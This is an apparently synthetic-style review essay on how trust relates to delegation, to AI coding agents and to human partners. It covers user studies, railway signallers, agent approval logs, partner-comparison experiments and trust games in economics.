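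In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) recorded what 20 professionals at a large technology company actually delegated. Five each came from data science, design, product management and software engineering. The main task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicted which employees would leave a company, and they were told to use a coding agent.

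The data did not show who had left, so participants had to invent a plausible substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct the substitute from certain measurements and then predict it from the same measurements. The resulting model looked over 90% accurate but had learned nothing about why people leave. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this fault.

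Two researchers watched recordings of each session and rated human involvement from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (the person is continuously involved). Their initial ratings matched in half the sessions and never differed by more than one level. They settled disagreements by discussion. Participants had used the same scale beforehand to describe the role of AI agents in their usual work.

The stated and observed ratings of involvement were only weakly related. Among the 12 participants with less data-science expertise, seven were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. On average, their observed rating was about one level lower. A designer who had described human-led work sent the agent only two prompts in the session, one containing the entire assignment. The eight experts were, on average, about as involved as they had said.

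Some of this gap may come from the question rather than poor self-knowledge, since participants described their usual work but the task was unfamiliar to many of them. One data scientist said they read only the agent's summaries in daily work but would start more manually with a new dataset.

Before the task, participants also answered four questions about trust in AI and comfort with delegating to it, which Ma and colleagues combined into a single trust score. People with higher scores finished more confident in their work (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with how they had used the AI (0.53). But the score did not detectably predict how complete or how sound their work was. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

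Ma and colleagues published each person's trust score and main way of working, which allows a rough comparison, but they don't report a correlation between trust and observed delegation. The trust scores are standardised, so their average is zero.

| Way of doing the analysis | People | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Steered the agent by hand | 6 | +0.68 |
| Delegated the work to the agent | 13 | −0.21 |
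| Refused to go ahead | 1 | −1.30 |

On average, the people who delegated had less trust in AI than those who kept control. This is the opposite of what we would expect, especially since half of the trust questions were about comfort with delegating.

Expertise probably explains much of the difference in trust between the people who steered the agent by hand and those who delegated. Experts tended to have higher trust scores, and they had the skill to direct the agent. Five of the six people who steered by hand were experts, compared with three of the 13 who delegated. The difference in trust also appears among the eight experts alone, but eight people are too few to show much.

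Requiring people to use the agent probably contributed too. The designer with the lowest trust score delegated anyway, saying, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." If the designer could have asked a colleague or declined the task, low trust might have led to less delegation. Mandatory use removes those options, particularly for people who can't do the work themselves.

The deadline added to the pressure to delegate. People who delegated completed 68% of the required work on average, compared with 27% for those who steered by hand. Someone who barely trusts an agent may still delegate to avoid handing in an unfinished assignment.

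Participants who were observed to be more involved in their work understood it better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). How much they said they delegated did not reveal these differences, so an employer would have learned little about either outcome by asking them how closely they supervised their agents.

### Distrust without switching off

An older study looked at British railway signallers in their everyday work. They supervise a system that sets train routes automatically, and they can override single decisions, restrict the system on part of the track or switch it off. Researchers watched 21 experienced signallers for 90-minute periods at eight workstations and noted every five seconds what each was doing. Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about the system, including whether they trusted it.

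Three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted the system, yet only one chose not to use it, so at least two left it running despite their distrust. A researcher who recorded only whether the system was on would have found almost no variation that trust could explain.

The signallers' interventions were more informative. They spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, with individuals ranging from 1% to 19%. The researchers compared signallers who intervened more than colleagues at the same workstation with those who intervened less. The eight who intervened least reported more trust than the five who intervened most. This difference between people is in the expected direction and comes from work with real consequences.

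This evidence is weak. The researchers compared the answers to 19 statements for each of three behaviours, or 57 comparisons in all. We would expect about three to appear significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, and the researchers found nine. Chance probably doesn't explain all nine, but it could explain any single result, including the one for trust. The signallers also rated their trust afterwards, so a shift with many bad routing decisions could have both lowered their trust and made them intervene.

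Signallers who intervened less agreed more strongly that they knew how the system worked and why it made its decisions. This reported understanding distinguished the two groups at least as clearly as overall trust did. The time signallers spent monitoring had no detectable link with trust, which is slight evidence against Patton's suggestion that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

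One signaller worked at the same workstation on two days that both seemed to run smoothly, but intervened much more on one than on the other. The signaller filled in the trust questionnaire only once, so the trust rating can't explain the difference.

### Approval settings and habit

Logs of coding agents record delegation on a much larger scale. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can write and run software on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action. A user who read and approved a proposed action was adopting it, while a user who let the agent act without asking permission was delegating.

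The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a company's study of how people's supervision of an AI agent changed with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had completed roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps versus 5% for new users. Many had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

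*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's own report, reposted by The Greek Courier, says the gradual change suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that some users may instead have adjusted the default setting to suit their existing preferences. The logs contain no trust ratings, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rise could even occur without anyone changing their behaviour, if cautious people were more likely to stop using the agent. Suppose that 100 people start using an agent, of whom 20 always let it act without approval and 80 never do. If all 20 are still using it after 750 sessions, but only 30 of the 80 are, the rate among the remaining users will have doubled from 20% to 40% (20 ÷ 50). Following the same people over time would rule this out, but it wouldn't show whether trust, convenience or better software had changed their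 behaviour.

Users may also approve an agent's actions out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out single actions. Most of these actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate isn't necessarily a mistake. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. They may have examined plans more carefully because plans arrive less often and matter more.

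Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval becoming automatic, though a long run of safe requests could also have raised the testers' trust. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic published these results to support a new default setting, and they don't measure how much the testers trusted the agent.

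If approving does become a habit, approvals will stop reflecting how much people trust the agent. Someone who starts to doubt the agent may keep clicking "approve" for a while, as the operators in Lee and Moray's model kept using automatic control after their trust had fallen.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so users delegate most approvals as well as the work. People who had never chosen a setting began to delegate more, so logs from that week would show a jump in delegation even if nobody's trust had changed.

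Employers can set the default too. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Employees who keep the setting may trust the agent, may not know they can change it, or may think their employer expects them to keep it.

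## Experiments that compare human and machine partners

Most of the evidence so far comes from people working with machines, so it can't show whether trust predicts delegation to a colleague equally well. Researchers can test this with a partner comparison, in which they measure trust and delegation while people do the same task with either a human or a machine partner. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) reports two such experiments on simulated process control.

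### One controller, described in two ways

As in the plant experiments described earlier, operators ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to a partner. The partner was always the same automatic controller. Operators knew this in one condition, but in the other they thought the partner was another operator.

Using one controller in both conditions made the partners equally good at the job. Real colleagues would have varied in skill, and operators might have delegated more or less to them for that reason alone.

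In the first experiment, higher trust was associated with delegating more work, whether operators thought their partner was a person or a machine. The relationship was weaker when they thought the partner was a person. This is evidence that trust predicts delegation to people, though less well than it predicts delegation to machines.

Operators' trust changed in much the same way for both partners, and it dropped quickly when the partner's performance got worse. Trust in a human partner was less closely linked to who ran the pump, but this doesn't seem to be because operators overlooked that partner's mistakes. One possible reason is that operators felt ultimately responsible for what a machine did, but shared responsibility with a human partner.

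### How people think they appear to a partner

In the second experiment, Lewandowsky and colleagues found signs that delegation also depended on how trustworthy operators thought they would seem to a human partner. Operators who thought they would seem less trustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed colleague. This belief made no such difference with the automatic controller.

Lee and Moray found that people with low self-confidence tend to hand work to machines. If these operators' answers had reflected only doubt about their own skill, those answers should therefore have predicted delegation to the automatic controller too.

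Concern about appearances can also make people delegate less. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed avoided asking teaching staff for help because they feared looking incompetent. The two groups may differ because asking a question exposes a gap in a student's knowledge, whereas an operator who keeps the pump risks making mistakes that a colleague can see. If so, people will delegate more when doing the work themselves would make them look worse than handing it over would.

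This concern could weaken the correlation between trust and delegation without making trust less important. In this invented example, four operators rate their trust in a partner from 1 to 10.

| Operator | Trust in the partner | Expects a colleague to see them as | Work handed to a machine | Work handed to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4 | Trustworthy | 40% | 20% |
| Jamal | 4 | Untrustworthy | 40% | 60% |
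| Kira | 8 | Trustworthy | 60% | 40% |
| Leo | 8 | Untrustworthy | 60% | 80% |

With either partner, the two operators who rate their trust at 8 delegate 20 percentage points more, on average, than the two who rate it at 4. But the correlation between trust and delegation is 1 for the machine and only 0.45 for the colleague, because the operators also care about the colleague's opinion. A researcher who measured only trust might wrongly conclude that trust matters less to them when the partner is a colleague.

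It isn't clear how much of the weaker link in the first experiment arose this way. Operators may also have responded less strongly to each change in their trust when they thought the partner was human.

Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people would work together better if they judged more accurately how others see them. Suppose Jamal delegates work to a colleague because he thinks the colleague considers him unreliable, when the colleague actually considers him reliable. Jamal is then giving away work he could do just as well, and training him to judge the colleague's skill more accurately would not solve the problem.

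### Fairness in a tracking task

People may also divide work with a person in whatever way seems fair. *Play fair* (Wahn and Wiese, 2025) studied this with the six-target tracking task described earlier. Participants briefly met a person who they believed would be their partner, then sat in a separate room. The person left the laboratory, and a program did the partner's share without making mistakes. To seem human, the program took 2.2 seconds to select each target.

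Participants first did 25 trials alone, choosing how many targets to follow. In the next 50 trials, any targets they didn't choose went to the partner. They earned a point for every target that they or the partner identified correctly and lost a point for every error.

The researchers excluded two of the 26 participants, who did not believe that the partner was human. Another five had doubts but stayed in the analysis. Someone who suspects that the partner is a program may treat it like one, which would usually make human and machine partners look more alike. Doubts are therefore an unlikely explanation for the weaker link that Lewandowsky and colleagues found.

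Wahn and Wiese compared their results with those in *Offloading under cognitive load*. In that experiment, Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) used the same task and equipment but told students that the partner was a computer.

| | Computer partner | Supposed human partner |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 26 | 24 |
| People who described a fair or equal split | 4 | 18 |
| Most common estimate of how many targets the partner could follow | More than six | Four |
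| Partner's actual accuracy | 100% | 100% |

Wahn and Wiese conclude that people prefer an equal division of labour with a human partner but not with a computer. Participants' statements support this conclusion better than their behaviour does. Students with the computer partner followed 3.42 targets on average when alone and 2.68 when they had help. This left 3.32 for the computer, so the split was also close to equal.

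People seemed to hand fewer targets to the supposed human than to the computer, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.074). If the kind of partner made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 7% of such experiments. The researchers ran the two experiments separately instead of randomly assigning people to a partner, and 20 of the 26 participants in the human-partner experiment were women, compared with 11 of 26 in the computer-partner experiment.

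Any real difference in delegation could also come from how capable people think each partner is. Suppose Nora can reliably follow three of six targets and thinks a human partner can follow four. If she wants the highest score, she might keep two or three targets and hand over the rest, because handing over all six would overload the partner. But if she thinks a computer partner can follow more than six, she can hand over everything without losing a point. She would then delegate less to the human than to the computer even if she had no interest in fairness.

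Experiments with computer partners give this explanation mixed support. When Wahn and Schmitz offered students a puzzle, those who knew the computer was flawless handed over the whole task much more often than those who didn't. Without the puzzle, as in the experiments compared here, knowing this made less difference. Students who knew kept 2.19 targets on average, about half a target fewer than those who didn't, and this difference could be due to chance.

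The choice of targets is inconclusive. Participants gave the supposed human targets that started closer together than the computer's, which made them easier to follow. They may have done this out of consideration for a colleague, but it is also a sensible way to treat a partner who can follow only four targets.

Three-quarters of the participants brought up fairness themselves when asked how they had divided the work, which is the best evidence that it guided them. But people don't always know their reasons, and fairness is a flattering one to give. A better test would be to tell participants that their human partner has followed all six targets perfectly in the past. Those who care mainly about fairness would still split the targets equally, while those who had been protecting a weaker partner would hand over more.

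Wahn and Wiese measured only one part of trust, belief in the partner's ability, by asking participants how many targets they thought the partner could follow. They did not ask how much participants trusted the partner.

The researchers did ask about trust in the computer-partner experiments. Wahn and colleagues combined data from the students in the experiment described above with data from 26 others who knew that the computer was flawless. Neither general trust in automation nor ratings of this computer's reliability and competence detectably predicted how many targets the 52 students delegated to it. The standardised coefficients were −0.12 and −0.18, both compatible with zero and with modest effects in either direction.

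A trust questionnaire did not predict delegation to the machine, so if it had also failed to predict delegation to the supposed human, this would not have shown that people and machines differ.

### More delegation to AI than to people

Other experiments have compared how much people delegate to each kind of partner. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants' decisions affected their pay. Each participant stated their willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

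Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people's reluctance to use algorithms may have less to do with distrusting AI than with wanting to make their own decisions. For example, someone who would earn most by delegating every decision might delegate 60% of them when the partner is an AI and 50% when it is a person. Distrust of AI can't explain why they keep half the decisions when the partner is a person.

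That is a good argument against a special distrust of AI as the main cause, but it is less convincing as evidence that trust hardly matters. Participants could have distrusted both agents, or believed they would do better themselves than the performance figures implied. The comparison is based on willingness to delegate, so it can't distinguish a wish for control from low trust in anyone else's decisions. Asking participants how well they expected each agent to do would help.

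Wahn and colleagues describe earlier research in which people predicting students' academic success tended to rely on a human forecaster even when an algorithm was more accurate. They also note that people can quickly become averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Whether people delegate more to a human or a machine therefore depends partly on the task and on what they have seen the partner do.

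A much larger experiment let people work freely with their partners. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair made advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared online workspace. The AI could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything its human teammate could except submit the finished advertisement.

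People delegated 17% more work to AI partners than to human ones. Those working with AI also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages, a larger share of which contained suggestions, instructions and plans. A larger share of the messages in all-human teams was social or emotional, for example to build rapport or express concern.

Ju and Aral expected this because people may not want to overburden a human colleague, give them an unfair share of the work or owe them a favour. These social concerns could make people delegate less to a human than to an AI, even when they trust both equally.

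But the partners also differed in what they could do. In the tracking and plant experiments, the same program played both partners, so only its description changed. Here, people worked with either a real person or a real AI, which wrote better text but helped produce worse images. People may have delegated more to the AI because it wrote well or replied promptly. A human partner can also hand work back, so two people who both want to delegate will partly offset each other's delegation.

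The delegation figures come from records of the teams' work, not from trust ratings, so they don't show whether people trusted the AI more or merely felt freer to give it work. Ju and Aral later ran the advertisements on the social network X, but that part of the study tested how the public responded to them, not why people delegated.

An experiment by Weis and Wiese, which Wahn and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing whether expectations affect delegation differently for human and machine partners. Participants solved arithmetic or social problems and could get help from another person, a robot shown in a picture, or an app. The experimenters described each helper as an expert either in that kind of task or in something else. This description greatly affected how much participants delegated to the app, but it affected delegation to the person and the robot less.

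This resembles the weaker link in the pasteurisation plant, since expected ability is close to trust and mattered less when the helper was a person. The result also has an advantage over a correlation because the experimenters changed the expectation. But expectations mattered less for the robot too, so the difference was not simply between people and machines. People may assume that a person or a robot has some general ability beyond its stated speciality, while an app does only what its makers designed it to do. If so, the descriptions changed expectations less for the person and the robot, and the smaller effect on delegation to them doesn't show that people ignored what they expected.

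### Trust before and after mistakes

Comparing two partners can also mislead if people trust one more than the other from the start. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022) tested people on sums or on identifying emotions in photographs of faces. Participants saw the answers of an AI, a social robot or a person before giving their own. The partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start and after every four problems.

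The analysis included 156 people, 26 for each combination of task and partner. Before the arithmetic task, people trusted the AI more than the human. The researchers found no such difference before the emotion task, perhaps because people think computers are good at arithmetic. During the first 12 problems, people trusted the AI more than the human across both tasks. Trust in the AI then fell more steeply when the mistakes began, and after that the researchers detected no difference in trust between the partners.

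Average trust in the robot was generally between trust in the AI and trust in the human, but the only reliable differences were between the AI and the human. Human-like features may change trust in a machine, which complicates comparing people with machines in general. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, which compares human suggestions with AI ones, therefore used an AI with no human-like appearance or behaviour.

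Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, found nearly the opposite pattern with partners who were physically present. Participants built block structures with guidance from either a person or a human-like robot. The partner first gave correct guidance, then made a mistake, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

Participants trusted the robot less than the person at the start, but their trust fell more after the person's mistake than after the robot's. By the end, trust in the robot had returned to its original level, while trust in the person had not fully recovered.

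Maehigashi and colleagues found that trust fell more steeply for the AI, while Guo found that it fell more steeply for the human. In both experiments, though, people lost more trust in the partner they had trusted more at first. The running average described earlier would produce this pattern even if people reacted to human and machine mistakes in the same way. For example, if trust runs from 0 to 100 and each outcome moves it 30% of the way towards 100 after a success or towards 0 after a mistake, one mistake lowers trust by 24 points when it starts at 80 and by 15 points when it starts at 50.

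| | Partner with higher initial trust | Partner with lower initial trust |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 60 |
| After one mistake | 56 | 42 |
| After one later success | 69.2 | 59.4 |

The more trusted partner loses 24 points after the mistake, and the less trusted one loses 18. After one success, the less trusted partner is almost back to its starting level, while the more trusted one is still about 11 points short. This matches the order of events in Guo's experiment, including the incomplete recovery for the human.

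The rule can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Guo's experiment came to see the robot as more benevolent over time, which a record of right and wrong guidance wouldn't predict. Neither experiment establishes whether people forgive humans more or less readily than machines. To test that, researchers would need human and machine partners whom participants trust equally at the start.

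Neither experiment measured delegation. In the experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, participants saw the partner's answer first, so the relevant behaviour would have been adopting that answer. The researchers instead analysed how often participants were correct, and detected no difference between the kinds of partner. But accuracy is a poor guide to reliance when the problem is a two-digit sum. The human partner had supposedly answered the problems in advance, so participants had little reason to worry about how they appeared to that person.

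Guo asked how willing participants were to rely on their partner. Willingness to rely on the robot seemed to return to its original level after the apology, but the gap in willingness between the robot and the human widened again, even as the gap in perceived benevolence narrowed. People may therefore come to think better of a robot without becoming equally willing to depend on it. Guo measured willingness with a questionnaire, so what participants would have delegated remains unknown.

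Actual use can contradict what people say about the two partners. In a visual-detection experiment that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2002, people said they preferred automated help to human help, but they were more likely to reject the automated aid than the human aid when they should have used it. Trust could still have predicted use within each group, because the people who trusted the automated aid most could have used it more than others did.

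Pearson and colleagues (2016) gave 126 undergraduates conflicting advice from a person and an automated tool, and found that workload and perceived risk affected trust in the two sources differently. Someone who trusts both sources highly must still reject one when their advice conflicts, so high trust in one predicts little about the choice if trust in the other is just as high. The choice depends on the difference in trust, much as the choice to use a controller depends on trust relative to self-confidence.

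### What each comparison measured

Wheeler and colleagues note that researchers have rarely asked people how much they trust an agent, a human worker and a mixed team with the same activity. The experiments below have a related limitation, since only the plant experiments measured both trust and delegation for a human and a machine partner. They found that the link between trust and delegation was weaker for the human partner but still present. A dash means the comparison gives no estimate of this link.

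| Study | Partner | Task | Trust measure | Delegation measure | Link found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewandowsky and colleagues, first experiment | Automatic controller, or the same controller described as a person | Running a simulated plant | Trust in the partner | Control of a pump | Positive for both, weaker for the supposed human |
| Lewandowsky and colleagues, second experiment | Automatic controller or supposed human | Running a simulated plant | Trust, and how trustworthy operators thought they appeared | Control of a pump | Perceived appearance mattered for the supposed human only |
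| Wahn and colleagues | Computer | Following moving targets | General trust in automation and ratings of this partner, after the task | Targets given up | None detected |
| Wahn and Wiese | Supposed human | Following moving targets | None; believed ability only | Targets given up | — |
| Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf | AI agent and human agent | Hiring and forecasting | Not part of the main comparison | Willingness to delegate, with pay at stake | — |
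| Ju and Aral | AI agent or real person | Making advertisements | Not part of the main comparison | Work left to the partner | — |
| Maehigashi and colleagues | AI, robot or supposed human | Sums and recognising emotions | Repeated one-item rating | None | — |
| Guo | Robot or real person | Building with blocks | Questionnaire at three points | None; stated willingness to rely only | — |

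## Economic games and the reasons trust may not predict behaviour toward people

Apart from the plant experiments, there is little direct evidence on whether trust predicts delegation to people, but economists have studied a similar choice since the 1990s. In the trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides whether to give some of it back. Some economists have also asked the players how much they trust other people, so we can check whether their answers predict what they do.

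### The trust game in numbers

In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) ran the game with Harvard students. The sender started with $15 and the receiver with nothing. The sender could hand over any part of the $15, the experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the receiver decided how much to return.

| Sender hands over | Receiver gets | Receiver returns | Sender ends with | Receiver ends with |
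|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $15 | $0 |
| $10 | $20 | $12 | $17 | $8 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 | $5 | $20 |
| $15 | $30 | $15 | $15 | $15 |

The money sent is doubled, so sending it makes the pair richer, but the sender gains only if the receiver returns more than half of the doubled amount. As in delegation, the sender gives up control before seeing what the partner will do. The amount sent is behaviour, while the sender's trust is closer to what they expect to get back.

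### General trust and money sent

Social surveys have long asked whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Glaeser and colleagues asked students this question three to four weeks before the game, so the students probably didn't choose an amount to match their answer.

Among the 96 senders, those who thought most people could be trusted sent an average of only 22 cents more than those who did not. This estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from about $1.80 less to $2.20 more. The students had also met their partners face to face, which tends to make senders more generous, and 71% of senders sent the full $15, which left little variation for a survey answer to predict.

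Only two of the twelve measures of trusting attitudes had a detectable link with the amount sent, and both were about strangers. For example, students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. With twelve measures, one or two might look predictive by chance, but these two predicted sending only when the partners were strangers, as we would expect if the link were real.

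Past behaviour was also informative. Students who often lent money or possessions, or left their door unlocked, sent somewhat more (a correlation of 0.22).

The same students also stated how much it was worth to them to have an assistant drop an envelope addressed to them, with $10 inside, in a public place. This value depends on how likely they think a passer-by is to return the envelope. Their valuations had a correlation of only 0.16 with the amounts they sent in the trust game. If two kinds of trusting behaviour are so weakly related, a general question about trust can't predict both well.

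Later studies gave mixed results. In *Understanding Trust*, Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales cite one that also found no link between answers to the general trust question and how much money people sent. They also cite two larger studies, of German and Dutch households, in which other survey measures of trust did predict how much people sent.

Their own experiment helps explain the disagreement. They gave 502 business students $50 each and tripled whatever the students sent to a receiver. The students then estimated how much a receiver would return for each possible amount, and earned $10 for every estimate close to the truth. The researchers also measured how willing the students were to take risks and to cooperate at a cost to themselves.

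Students who thought most people could be trusted sent about $2.50 more than other students, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Sapienza and colleagues controlled for expected returns, the difference shrank to about $1.60 and could easily have been due to chance. Expected returns clearly predicted sending, and adding them to the model raised the variance it explained from 7% to 15%. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected returns went with a 24% increase in the average amount sent, equivalent to a standardised coefficient of about 0.3.

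That is about as strong as the link between trust in an AI adviser and adoption of its advice, which had a correlation of about 0.25 in two experiments. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and the students stated their expectations after sending, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice. Even so, trust seems to predict behaviour toward people when researchers ask about the particular thing a person has to rely on. The weak results come mostly from questions about people in general. Experiments with AI showed the same difference between general and specific trust.

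Expectations still left most of the variation in sending unexplained. Students who were more willing to take risks or to cooperate sent more. Expectations also had no detectable effect when Sapienza and colleagues asked about amounts below $20. A sender who gives away $12.50 has $37.50 left, exactly what the receiver gets after tripling, so anyone who sends less than that still has more than the receiver even if nothing comes back. The researchers suggest that small transfers are closer to charity than to trust. Charity is one reason the amount sent to a person may not reflect trust, and it should matter less when the partner is a machine that has no use for money.

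### Respect and betrayal

Two other explanations concern what it means to trust or distrust another person. The psychologist David Dunning and colleagues propose that people feel obliged to treat a stranger as someone of good character, whatever they privately expect. Keeping the money would imply that the stranger is a cheat. To test this, they compared a trust game with a lottery that had the same stakes and odds, and found that people were more willing to hand money to a stranger than to risk it in the lottery.

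The economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser propose that people dislike being betrayed, beyond disliking the loss of money. They asked participants how likely a good outcome would have to be before they would take the risk. Participants demanded better odds when another person would decide the outcome than when it was left to chance.

Respect should make people hand over more than their expectations justify, and fear of betrayal should make them hand over less. Either can hide the effect of trust. Suppose Omar and Petra can each keep $10 or give it to a partner, who will return either $20 or nothing. Omar puts the chance of getting the $20 at 40%, and Petra puts it at 70%. The first required chance in the table is the break-even point for handing over the money, and the others are invented.

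| What matters to them | Chance they require | Omar expects 40% | Petra expects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own winnings | 50% | Keeps the money | Hands it over |
| Winnings and showing respect | 30% | Hands it over | Hands it over |
| Winnings and avoiding betrayal | 80% | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |

Petra trusts the partner more in every row, but this makes a difference only in the first. If the partner is a machine that nobody can insult and that cannot betray anyone, both people should again require about 50%, and trust should again predict their behaviour.

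This doesn't always happen when respect or betrayal matters. If some people expected a 10% chance and others 90%, trust would separate them in all three rows. So finding that people hand over more or less to a person than to a lottery doesn't by itself show that trust predicts their behaviour badly. Researchers would also have to measure each person's expectations and check how closely behaviour follows them.

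The two findings are hard to reconcile because people seem to prefer a person to a lottery in one test and the reverse in the other. This may be because naming a minimum chance in advance feels less personal than refusing a particular stranger, so people feel less obliged to show respect. Some people may also worry mainly about giving offence, and others about being cheated. These differences would make behaviour vary for reasons unrelated to expectations, which would further weaken the correlation.

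### Keeping control

Delegating also means giving up a decision. People who like to decide for themselves may want a partner to be clearly better than they are before delegating. This should apply to machine partners as much as to human ones. It could explain why trust is only a modest predictor of delegation in general, but it can't explain a weaker link with human partners unless people mind giving up control to a person more than to a machine.

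*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, finds some support for a preference for control. For example, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants delegated too little to both humans and AI. In earlier work by the same researchers, feedback about performance made people rely on AI more but rarely removed their wish to stay in charge. Feedback is a useful test because it should correct mistaken expectations without changing how much people enjoy deciding.

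People may also keep control because they overrate themselves. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers often did not delegate hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own recruiting skill. When the managers learned about their own errors, they delegated more. Feedback about the partner alone would not have corrected that mistake. To isolate a preference for control, researchers would need to give people accurate feedback about both the partner and themselves, then measure how reluctant they still are to delegate.

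### Blame after delegation

When a decision affects someone else, the person delegating it may also think about who will take the blame. If people can escape blame by delegating to a machine, they may delegate to one they don't trust. This would weaken the link between trust and delegation for machines, so it can't explain a weaker link for people. But someone who expects to be blamed for a partner's mistakes may keep work that a trusted partner would do well.

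Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people are more lenient towards those who delegate to machines. Their 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was another participant in one group and, in the other, an algorithm whose accuracy was set to match the participants'. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and the recipient received extra money if it was correct.

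Participants could also raise or lower the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to €4. They chose the adjustment for each possible case before learning what had happened. The table shows the average adjustment when the answer was wrong.

| Type of agent | Person used own answers | Person delegated | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +€0.73 | +€0.83 | €0.10 |
| Machine | +€0.85 | +€1.30 | €0.44 |

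(Participants rewarded failure on average, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.)

Delegating to a machine produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.041), but delegating to a human did not (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines.

Participants do not seem to have taken advantage of this. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, and the difference could be due to chance. Participants' view of their own performance did predict delegation, with each additional error they believed they had made raising the odds of delegating by about 50%. Feier and colleagues showed participants how well the agents performed but did not ask how much they trusted them, so the experiment can't show whether blame weakened the link between trust and delegation.

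The motive may be stronger for moral decisions. Irlenbusch cites two experiments by Hüholt and Szech in which participants delegated choices affecting real donations to AI more often than to another person. The puzzle task gave people less to feel guilty about, since nobody gained by harming the other participant.

### Games with AI partners

We can test these explanations by replacing the human partner with an AI. When people expect the same return from both, they should hand more money to the human if respect or generosity matters most, but more to the AI if fear of betrayal does. A good test also needs to measure what return people expect, since they may expect a different one from each partner.

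The largest of these experiments measured expectations only loosely. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had participants play several economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on the partner's behalf. In their trust game, the sender could keep all five units of money or send two, which the experimenters tripled. Senders chose once for the case where the partner would decide how much to return and once for the case where ChatGPT would. They sent the money 74% of the time when the human decided and 62% when ChatGPT did.

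A real person received the money in both cases, so the gap can't arise simply because machines have no use for money. Fear of betrayal would predict a gap in the opposite direction. But senders may have expected ChatGPT to return less. Dvorak and colleagues did not ask how much senders expected back, but in a questionnaire after the games, participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 compared with 2.25, on a scale from 0 to 4). Senders who expected less would have been right, because the early version of ChatGPT in the experiment often returned little.

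Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied the description of the partner to change what people could expect. Each of the 400 American participants had 10 tokens, and the experimenters tripled any they sent to the partner. The description said whether the partner was a human or an AI agent, whether it wanted what was best for the participant (which the researchers call "warm") or for itself, and whether its skill in the game was 1 or 10 out of 10.

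| Partner | Wants what is best for itself | Wants what is best for the participant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.85 tokens | 6.31 tokens | 1.46 |
| AI agent | 3.47 tokens | 6.32 tokens | 2.85 |

The partner's intentions made about twice as much difference when the partner was an AI as when it was a human. Samson and Zaleskiewicz tested this contrast directly and found it statistically significant (p = 0.04). They had predicted that warmth would matter more for humans and skill more for AI.

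Participants sent as much to a well-meaning AI as to a well-meaning human, but they were more willing to hold back from a selfish AI than from a selfish human. This pattern resembles what we would expect if respect limits how badly people treat one another. Simple generosity towards humans fits less well, because participants should then also have sent more to well-meaning humans.

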